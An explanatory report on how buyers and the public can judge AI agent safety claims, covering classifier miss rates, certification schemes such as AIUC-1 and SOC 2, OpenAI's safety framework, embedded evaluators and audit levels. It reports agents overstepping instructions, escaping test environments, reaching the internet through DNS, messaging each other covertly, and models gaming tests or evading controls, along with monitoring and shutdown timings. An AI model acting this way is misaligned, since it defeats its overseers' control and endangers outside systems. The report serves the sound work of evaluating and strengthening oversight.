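Measured miss rates also depend heavily on the choice of cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports Anthropic's finding that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions (nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%). It also describes a separate stress test on 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service, in which auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions (115 of 142). Some actions in that test never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without review. Neither miss rate measures harm, and a company's own rate would depend on what it asks its agents to do.

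Simulations can produce figures that look like field results. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) modelled an AI agent escaping from a test environment. The simulated incident rate was 2.50% with weak controls and 0.30% with layered ones, a reduction of 88%. The 95% interval for the first figure is only 2.40% to 2.60%, but its width reflects the number of simulated runs, and more runs would narrow it further. Varying the assumptions produced reductions from 74% to 98%. This helps show which assumptions matter, but it doesn't show that the controls reduced incidents in a real system.

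### What NIST's proof establishes

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, from Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the proof is right, no validation result for a fixed set of guardrails can be final.

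The argument concerns a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a large number n, the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many such prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less. If the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, then print that prompt. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so because n is large, the program is shorter than n. It would therefore print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

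Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the argument in the 2025 version of the paper. The unprovable statement in that argument is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without settling that question. For example, a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The conclusion may well be true of filters that have to let ordinary language through, but the adaptive attacks that broke most of the 12 defences tested by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for it.

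The paper doesn't prove that continuous monitoring works either. Vassilev counts monitoring among the checkers, so any limit on filters would apply to monitors too. The paper says only that updating a policy with newly discovered attacks "may be effective". NIST's announcement recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The advice is sensible, but only field measurements can show how much harm it prevents. The proof also doesn't include an estimate of how many successful prompts exist or how hard they are to find, or a method for finding them.

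Some protections don't depend on recognising a malicious prompt. If the shop's payment provider refunds only the original card, an attacker can't get $1,900 sent to a new one however they word an email, although they might still cause harm in some other way. The shop would need to repeat its live exercises for the controls that do have to interpret language, as attacks and its own system change.

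## What does a certificate say about an AI system?

Measurements from live use are scarce, so buyers often ask AI suppliers for a certificate instead. A certificate supports a claim that requirements have been met. Its value depends on what the assessor examined, how closely, and how much has changed since the assessment.

Suppose the online shop buys its refund agent from a supplier whose website displays several security badges. The shop mainly wants to know whether a stranger's email could get the agent to pay out $1,900. Even a genuine badge may be no evidence about that if the assessor examined only the supplier's policies, not the agent.

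### Five schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | How they check | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing its AI work | A certification body | Documents and interviews | Three years, with yearly checks |
| SOC 2 | An organisation's controls over the service it provides | An accounting firm | Evidence that the controls exist and, in a Type II report, that they worked | One date (Type I) or an observation period (Type II) |
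| Common Criteria | One version of a product in one configuration | An accredited laboratory | Tests of the product against the vendor's stated claims | The time of the evaluation |
| CSA STAR for AI | An organisation's controls, compared with the AI Controls Matrix | The supplier itself or an outside assessor, depending on the level | A questionnaire or an audit | The time of the answers or the audit |
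| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | An outside auditor and AIUC, the company behind the standard | An audit plus simulated attacks on the agent | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |

Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that an organisation defines the scope of its own ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The supplier could therefore leave out the refund agent and certify only its internal use of AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the main audit takes three to nine days or more and consists of reading documents and meeting the people responsible for the system and its controls. An assessor might ask who owns the refund agent's risks and what the supplier changed after the last failure. A supplier that can't answer these questions well is probably a poor choice, but the answers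 don't show how the agent would handle a malicious email.

National accreditation bodies check certifiers too. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the questions it uses to review certifiers of AI management systems. Its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires a certifier to keep authority over its own decisions, including refusals and suspensions, and to have an enforceable contract covering every client site in scope.

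A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, although suppliers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A report might show that the supplier promptly removes the accounts of staff who leave, which matters to the shop because a former employee could otherwise change the agent's settings. But the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. The AICPA is taking comments on proposed updates to the criteria until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

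STAR for AI uses the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. At the first level, a supplier answers the questionnaire itself, so the shop learns only what the supplier chooses to disclose. An outside assessor adds a check on those answers. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* makes organisations that use AI services responsible for their own controls. A supplier's good result would therefore not cover the shop's own approval queue.

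### From a vendor's claims to a Common Criteria certificate

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, predates AI agents by decades. It is useful here because its documents state exactly what a certificate covers. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, explained the certification process to Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

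The vendor first writes a Security Target, which defines the product and the vendor's security claims for it. Vendors often base it on a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for a type of product such as smartcards. An accredited laboratory then evaluates the product in a defined configuration against the claims in the Security Target. The certificate states an assurance level, which describes how rigorous the evaluation was. According to Bakhtina, "meets the criteria" means the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the defined scope.

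A refund agent's Security Target might claim that no refund above $200 goes out without staff approval. The evaluated configuration might be version 4.2 with the approval queue on, text-only email and one payment provider. If the laboratory confirms the claim, the shop has good evidence about that configuration. If the shop then installs version 4.3 and lets customers attach photographs, it is using a configuration the laboratory did not evaluate.

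A higher assurance level means that the laboratory examined the vendor's claims more rigorously, not that the vendor claimed more. A laboratory could examine the $200 claim with great rigour even if the Security Target contained no claim about ten refunds of $190. A Protection Profile reduces this problem because it sets the same minimum requirements for rival vendors. Without one, the certificates a buyer compares may cover different claims.

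FIPS 140, an American scheme for cryptography, is narrower. It validates the hardware or software that performs encryption, but not the application around it. An agent could encrypt customers' addresses with a validated module, then decrypt them and email them to an attacker.

Bakhtina thinks a purchasing manager with an hour should look for the exact product and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and anything declared out of scope. This is sensible advice for AI certificates too, but an hour may not be enough, since Common Criteria documents can run to about 100 pages.

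### Flaws disclosed after certification

In a 2024 analysis, Bakhtina's team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, Zorz reports. A certificate's documents can't cover flaws disclosed after the assessor finished, so a buyer who relies on them alone will miss many of the product's known vulnerabilities.

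The share of flaws disclosed after certification doesn't show that the evaluations failed. Suppose researchers publish four flaws in a product before certification and six afterwards. The laboratory might have found another six during its evaluation, which the vendor fixed before anyone could exploit them, or it might have found none. The share disclosed after certification is 6 in 10 either way, because the public count leaves out flaws that the vendor fixes without disclosing them.

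The share also depends on how long researchers had to find flaws before and after certification. If a product was on sale for one year before certification and four years after, and researchers disclosed flaws at a steady rate, 80% of disclosures would come after certification even if the evaluation had no effect. Some matched flaws may also affect later versions or features outside the evaluated configuration. To find out whether certification helps, researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones over the same period.

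A certificate probably goes out of date faster for an AI agent than for a smartcard. The supplier can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon, and the model provider can replace the underlying model. Someone at the shop using the agent can connect a new tool without telling the supplier. An agent's certificate therefore needs a very precise description of what the assessor examined, repeated testing, or preferably both.

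### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for agents. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to build insurance, auditing and certification for agents. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reproduces the standard as released on 15 July.

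The release has 51 current requirements, some of them optional, and two retired ones. The current requirements cover data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and harm to society (2). They include limiting the data an agent can reach, keeping logs, naming the person accountable for each type of change, and planning what to do when the agent causes harm.

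AIUC illustrates the scheme with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. An auditor would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that rate or transaction limits apply, and that the system records its tool calls. Testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope.

In this example, human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so the supplier could have a valid certificate for an agent that lacks the safeguard the shop relies on most. That may be reasonable, since some agents handle only trivial actions and a hard limit on payments can be more effective than a tired approver. But a shop could be wrong to assume that a person checks a certified agent's large refunds.

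AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. The applicant first decides which agents to include. AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the applicant fix them and runs the technical tests. Finally, an outside auditor evaluates the evidence. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. This review examines the agent much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does.

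Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose which products to submit, and which tools, data flows and settings the audit includes. A supplier with five agents could certify only the one that answers questions about opening hours, then put the badge on a page that advertises all five. Schellman says organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which would be more useful to buyers. The shop can find out which agent was certified by asking for its name, model version and list of tools.

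### Attack tests and quarterly retesting

Simulated attacks are AIUC-1's main advantage over an audit of documents alone. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, warns that these are variations within attack categories, not 5,000 distinct techniques. The total is therefore less informative than it looks, as is AgentDojo's total of 629 cases, which overlap.

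Five of the requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. These tests cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, made-up information, tool calls, and further risks that the applicant has defined. The last requirement is only as demanding as the applicant's list of risks. A separate requirement covers testing against prompt injection but does not specify how often it must happen.

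As worded, the five requirements also set no pass mark. They require the company to appoint experts to evaluate the agent, but they don't require that, say, fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The two requirements on harm to society are looser still, since a company may "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. The shop should therefore ask for the results and the pass mark as well as the certificate.

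An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which supplies AI customer service agents. AIUC also describes recurring technical evaluation and annual reassessment. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, including how long the company has to fix the problem. Until AIUC publishes one, a buyer can't assume that a certificate will be withdrawn promptly after a failed test.

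Retesting shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed. If an update breaks a safeguard at a random moment and the next test is certain to catch it, the fault lasts about six weeks on average before detection with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones. But a test may miss the fault, and an attacker might need only an afternoon to exploit it. For a refund agent, testing after every significant update would be better than waiting for the end of the quarter.

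AIUC itself recommends something similar in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, which lists changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess a system, including a new model version, new instructions, new tools and new approval thresholds. By that standard, the shop should reassess its agent if it raises the agent's limit from $200 to $500. AIUC also says that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. For example, the supplier may have passed with a payment limit that the shop then switched off.

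### One company with several jobs

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also has an insurance business that covers agents. For ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations do most of these jobs. Two international standards bodies write the standard, and certifiers such as BSI assess companies against it. Three accreditation bodies, from the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, have accredited BSI for that work, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI's only role in AIUC-1 is auditing operational controls.

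Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier that fails many applicants may lose business, and one that wrote the standard can also make it easier. AIUC has a further reason to be lenient because it helps applicants fix their gaps before it tests them, so a failure would reflect partly on its own advice.

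Some of this criticism applies to the other schemes too. Companies generally choose and pay their own SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers, and a firm known for quick, easy audits can win customers from a stricter one. Separating accreditation from certification doesn't remove that pressure, but it allows an accreditation body with no stake in a particular certificate to act against a lax certifier.

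AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would suffer if certified agents caused losses. This argument is serious because an insurer that approves a dangerous agent may have to pay claims, while an auditor who does so may never lose any money. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, because insurers would have their own capital behind their risk assessments.

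How well the argument fits AIUC depends on who pays those claims. Mindgard, drawing on media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A licensed partner issues the policies and is liable for the claims. Beazley is one named partner. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

Suppose that approving a doubtful agent brings in $50,000 in fees and adds $100,000 to expected insurance claims. A certifier that paid the claims itself would expect to lose $50,000 and would have good reason to refuse. If it instead lost 15 cents of commission for each extra dollar of claims, it would lose $15,000 in commission and still gain $35,000 overall. These figures are invented, and they leave out both the damage to the certifier's reputation and the response of the insurer, which would bear the $100,000 and could end the partnership if certified agents kept causing losses.

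The incentive also disappears when a certified company doesn't buy insurance, because its losses then don't affect AIUC's commission. The founders are right that insurance can give AIUC a reason to be strict, but that reason is probably weaker than "losses would hit us" suggests. Their argument would be much easier to judge if AIUC published how many applicants fail, how many certificates it withdraws, and how losses compare between certified and uncertified agents.

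AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If 200 suppliers pass the same tests and those tests miss an attack, someone who discovers the attack may be able to use it against all 200.

### The AICPA's joint offering

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reported that the AICPA had partnered with AIUC on a new certification. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

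The combination makes sense because each part covers something the other leaves out. An attack test might show that the refund agent ignores instructions hidden in emails, while a SOC 2 examination might show that only two employees can change its payment limit. An attacker who can't fool the agent might try to steal one of those employees' passwords instead.

"Comprehensive" is a claim about coverage, and combining two lists of requirements doesn't prove it. The shop could have both kinds of evidence and still not know how often its approvers miss a fake refund. As for "independent", accountants who do SOC 2 work must follow the AICPA's independence rules, which safeguard their part of the review. Those rules would offer less protection for the technical tests if AIUC continued to run them and decide who gets the AIUC-1 certificate.

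### The accusations against Delve

Independence rules help only if auditors follow them, and a dispute over SOC 2 reports shows how hard that can be for a buyer to check. The start-up Delve sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of its clients alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms approved those conclusions without genuine checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*).

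deepdelver's allegations include ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public page that listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. A few of the client's laptops allegedly had no disk encryption, yet Delve approved the client's compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health data. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accuser also claims that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended.

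The accusations draw on a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of client audit reports. IANS reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor conclusions in all 259 Type II reports were identical, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It describes the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates, and says customers can choose their own auditors. IANS's account, dated 31 March 2026, reports no finding by a court or regulator, so the fraud claims remain allegations.

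The matching text is weaker evidence than "493 of 494" might suggest. Honest audit firms also reuse wording, and a typing error in a template would spread to every report based on it. The repeated text suggests a common source but doesn't show whether anyone tested the controls. A conclusion that verifiably predates the end of the observation period would be much stronger evidence, since nobody can know in June whether a control will work through September. A report that marked a control as effective at a company that had never put it in place would also be much stronger evidence.

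If Delve did write the conclusions, that would be a serious breach even if every client's security was excellent. SOC 2 depends on an auditor who designs the tests and reaches a conclusion independently of whoever put the controls in place. Jeff Brown of IANS describes a Type II report as an attestation that "specific scoped controls operated effectively during a limited observation period". Without an independent auditor, the report would be little more than the company's own description of its controls.

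deepdelver's account also suggests why clients might not complain. The writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. A company that needs a report to close a sale may be happy with an easy audit, and the buyer who relies on the report isn't in the room. The AICPA does have a system in which accountants review one another's work, and its Peer Review Board has issued guidance on identifying risks in SOC 2 engagements, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

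Buyers can do some checking themselves. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. The shop could ask to check its supplier's controls the same way. If 30% of the controls on a long list didn't exist, a random check of eight would find at least one missing control about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 0.94). If only 5% were missing, the chance would be about 34%. A spot check will therefore probably catch a supplier that invented many of its controls, but it can easily miss an occasional gap. The shop can test the control it cares about most directly, by asking the supplier to submit a $201 refund and watching whether the refund waits in the queue.

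## Who checks the safety frameworks of leading AI developers?

The online shop's refund agent runs on a model that neither the shop nor its supplier built. A certificate for the agent might cover its payment limits and logs, but the company that trained the model has far more control over whether the model helps criminals write malicious software or tries to get around its restrictions. The leading developers manage such risks through safety frameworks they write themselves. They also run most of the tests and decide what to release, so anyone who relies on one of these frameworks is largely trusting the developer's own account.

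### From a danger threshold to a release decision

These frameworks generally have four parts. The developer identifies an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, called a danger threshold, and tests new models for it. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold must have. Senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

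In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step.

Each part of such a framework depends on a different claim, and needs different evidence.

| Part | The claim behind it | Evidence that could support it |
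|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models below it can't do serious harm of that kind. | Analysis of how such harm happens, and a lack of serious incidents involving weaker models |
| Tests | They show when a model has crossed the threshold. | Trials of what people achieve with a model, compared with its test scores |
| Safeguards | They stop both misuse and dangerous behaviour by the model itself. | Adaptive attacks, and monitoring records from real use |
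| Release decision | The company followed its own rules. | Internal records and staff interviews, preferably examined by an outsider |

A developer can follow its framework fully even if the framework is inadequate. Suppose the framework's only threshold for hacking is the ability to shut down a national power grid unaided. The developer could then, without breaking any of its own rules, release a model that can shut down hospitals.

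The same problem appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical. OpenAI could therefore have fully followed its rule on releasing High models, and the break-in would still have happened. In August, the company began rewriting its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the rules were outdated.

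Developers also compare their practices with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This could help a regulator check conformity, but such a comparison is not evidence that the thresholds are set correctly.

### Test scores and what people can do with a model

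Developers often test for dangerous biological knowledge by asking a model hard laboratory questions. If a threshold concerns helping novices, these tests cover only part of it, because the novices still have to handle the materials, notice when something has gone wrong and know what to ask. A model could answer every question correctly and be little use to someone who keeps contaminating the samples.

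*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices who worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The tasks together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

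This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to nearly a tripling. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Results on the individual tasks weakly suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

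The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result can't show that a current model is safe. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain much more from AI, or much less. The result does show that strong benchmark scores don't automatically lead to success in the lab, and that a developer can't tell how large a danger is from a score.

Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. This one took a summer, and the results came out about six months later. Researchers could use occasional trials to calibrate the quicker tests, by running both on the same models and seeing which test scores go with a real change in what people achieve. Even without that calibration, a developer can reasonably add safeguards when a model scores highly, since unnecessary safeguards would probably do far less harm than a missed danger.

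### OpenAI's safety cases

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts). Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of older industries is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

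In November, OpenAI described its approach from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold the model back, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

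The argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI tests the model's alignment beforehand, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. For public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including external tests for its most capable models, and investigates misuse afterwards.

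For a research model, the main claim of a safety case might be that the model can't cause harm outside its environment. Three smaller claims would support it: the isolation normally holds, monitors detect any failure, and someone stops the model in time. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This kind of adaptive attack is a good idea, but it is informative only if the models really try.

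An incident on 20 September provides evidence on the other two claims. An agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later. But OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work.

OpenAI now has a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That should remove most of the 2.5 hours. The 35 seconds doesn't include detection, however, so if detection still took 15 minutes, an agent could be online for that long before the 35 seconds began.

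The argument also needs evidence that the layers won't all fail together. If isolation fails in 1 training run in 100, the monitor misses 1 escape in 10, and the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in about 1 run in 1,000. But if whatever lets the agent out also hides it from the monitor, the rate is 1 in 100. In July, two separations failed because of a single service for fetching software packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to leave each other messages, and it gave them a route to the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers that it describes as independent. This is the right kind of repair, but readers outside the company can't check whether the layers are independent.

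### What outside reviewers can see

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model may do serious damage inside the company long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The July break-in supports the first reason, because it involved a research model that was never going to become a product, so no test of a finished product could have caught it.

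Apollo's solution is embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. Anthropic pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, the evaluator METR, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire.

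The access is narrower than an employee's. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators would spend four months inside OpenAI, with limits on what they could see. They planned to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and in particular:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens while staff are using the models
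- whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The review would help show whether the tests work, but not whether the isolation holds or whether OpenAI's leaders follow the framework when a release is at stake.

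NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

By early December the scope was in dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might be able to offer some evidence on whether that part of training rewards bad behaviour, but it couldn't verify how models behave when staff use them.

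The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Findings will take longer, because Transluce's six weeks last until at least late December and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, have each published an outside investigation of the July break-in, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to advise on its own investigation. Such investigations can test a developer's account of what went wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about faults that haven't caused an incident yet.

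### Four levels of assurance

An independent audit may involve only reading a few documents, or it may include interviewing staff and inspecting the training systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
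| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the whole company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
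| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Technical and organisational barriers made the top two levels unachievable, and Brundage and colleagues called for research and early trials to change that. When auditors working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 today find no problems, they cannot rule out that the company withheld the evidence.

The levels also help in assessing the OpenAI pilot. An evaluator who sees one part of one model's training in great detail may have deeper access than earlier testers did, but that doesn't satisfy AAL-2, which calls for a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance, because risk comes from how these interact. For example, an auditor who examined only a model might miss that nobody reads the monitor's alerts at weekends.

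Perhaps their most useful proposal for ordinary buyers is that each audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose an auditor confirms on 1 September that models in training can't reach the internet, assuming that the DNS settings are sound. If an agent reaches the internet through DNS on 20 September, the finding should lapse that day, but a fixed 12-month certificate would remain valid until the following September. A fixed term can also be too short, since a finding about how the board handles safety reports might stay accurate for two years.

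Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, carry out a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. However, somebody has to notice when an assumption fails. If only the developer can see its DNS settings, the auditor's finding will not lapse on time unless the developer promptly reports the fault.

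Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments or sell assurance, including Apollo, METR, Transluce and AIUC. They would gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know better than most people what developers refuse to show.

### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment's four steps. Each company agrees to put controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking into systems, and to have an internal team check those controls. It also agrees to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive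 the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

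The external auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the audit checks whether the company meets its own goals. If a developer intends its monitors to cover half of its internal use, and they do, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The auditor's task does not include judging whether half is enough.

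Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the signatories also did not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but anyone can check whether the accord contains these definitions.

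State legislators have begun to fill these gaps. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, covers measures in Illinois, California and Virginia.

| Measure | Assessor's qualifications and independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | "Independent", with no definition and no required qualifications | No terms in the auditor clause | Reports go to a committee of the board |
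| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third party, every year | Sets requirements | Sets requirements |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups write standards for assessors, and auditors must register with the state | Depends on the procedures that the working groups write | AB 1405 includes transparency rules for auditors |
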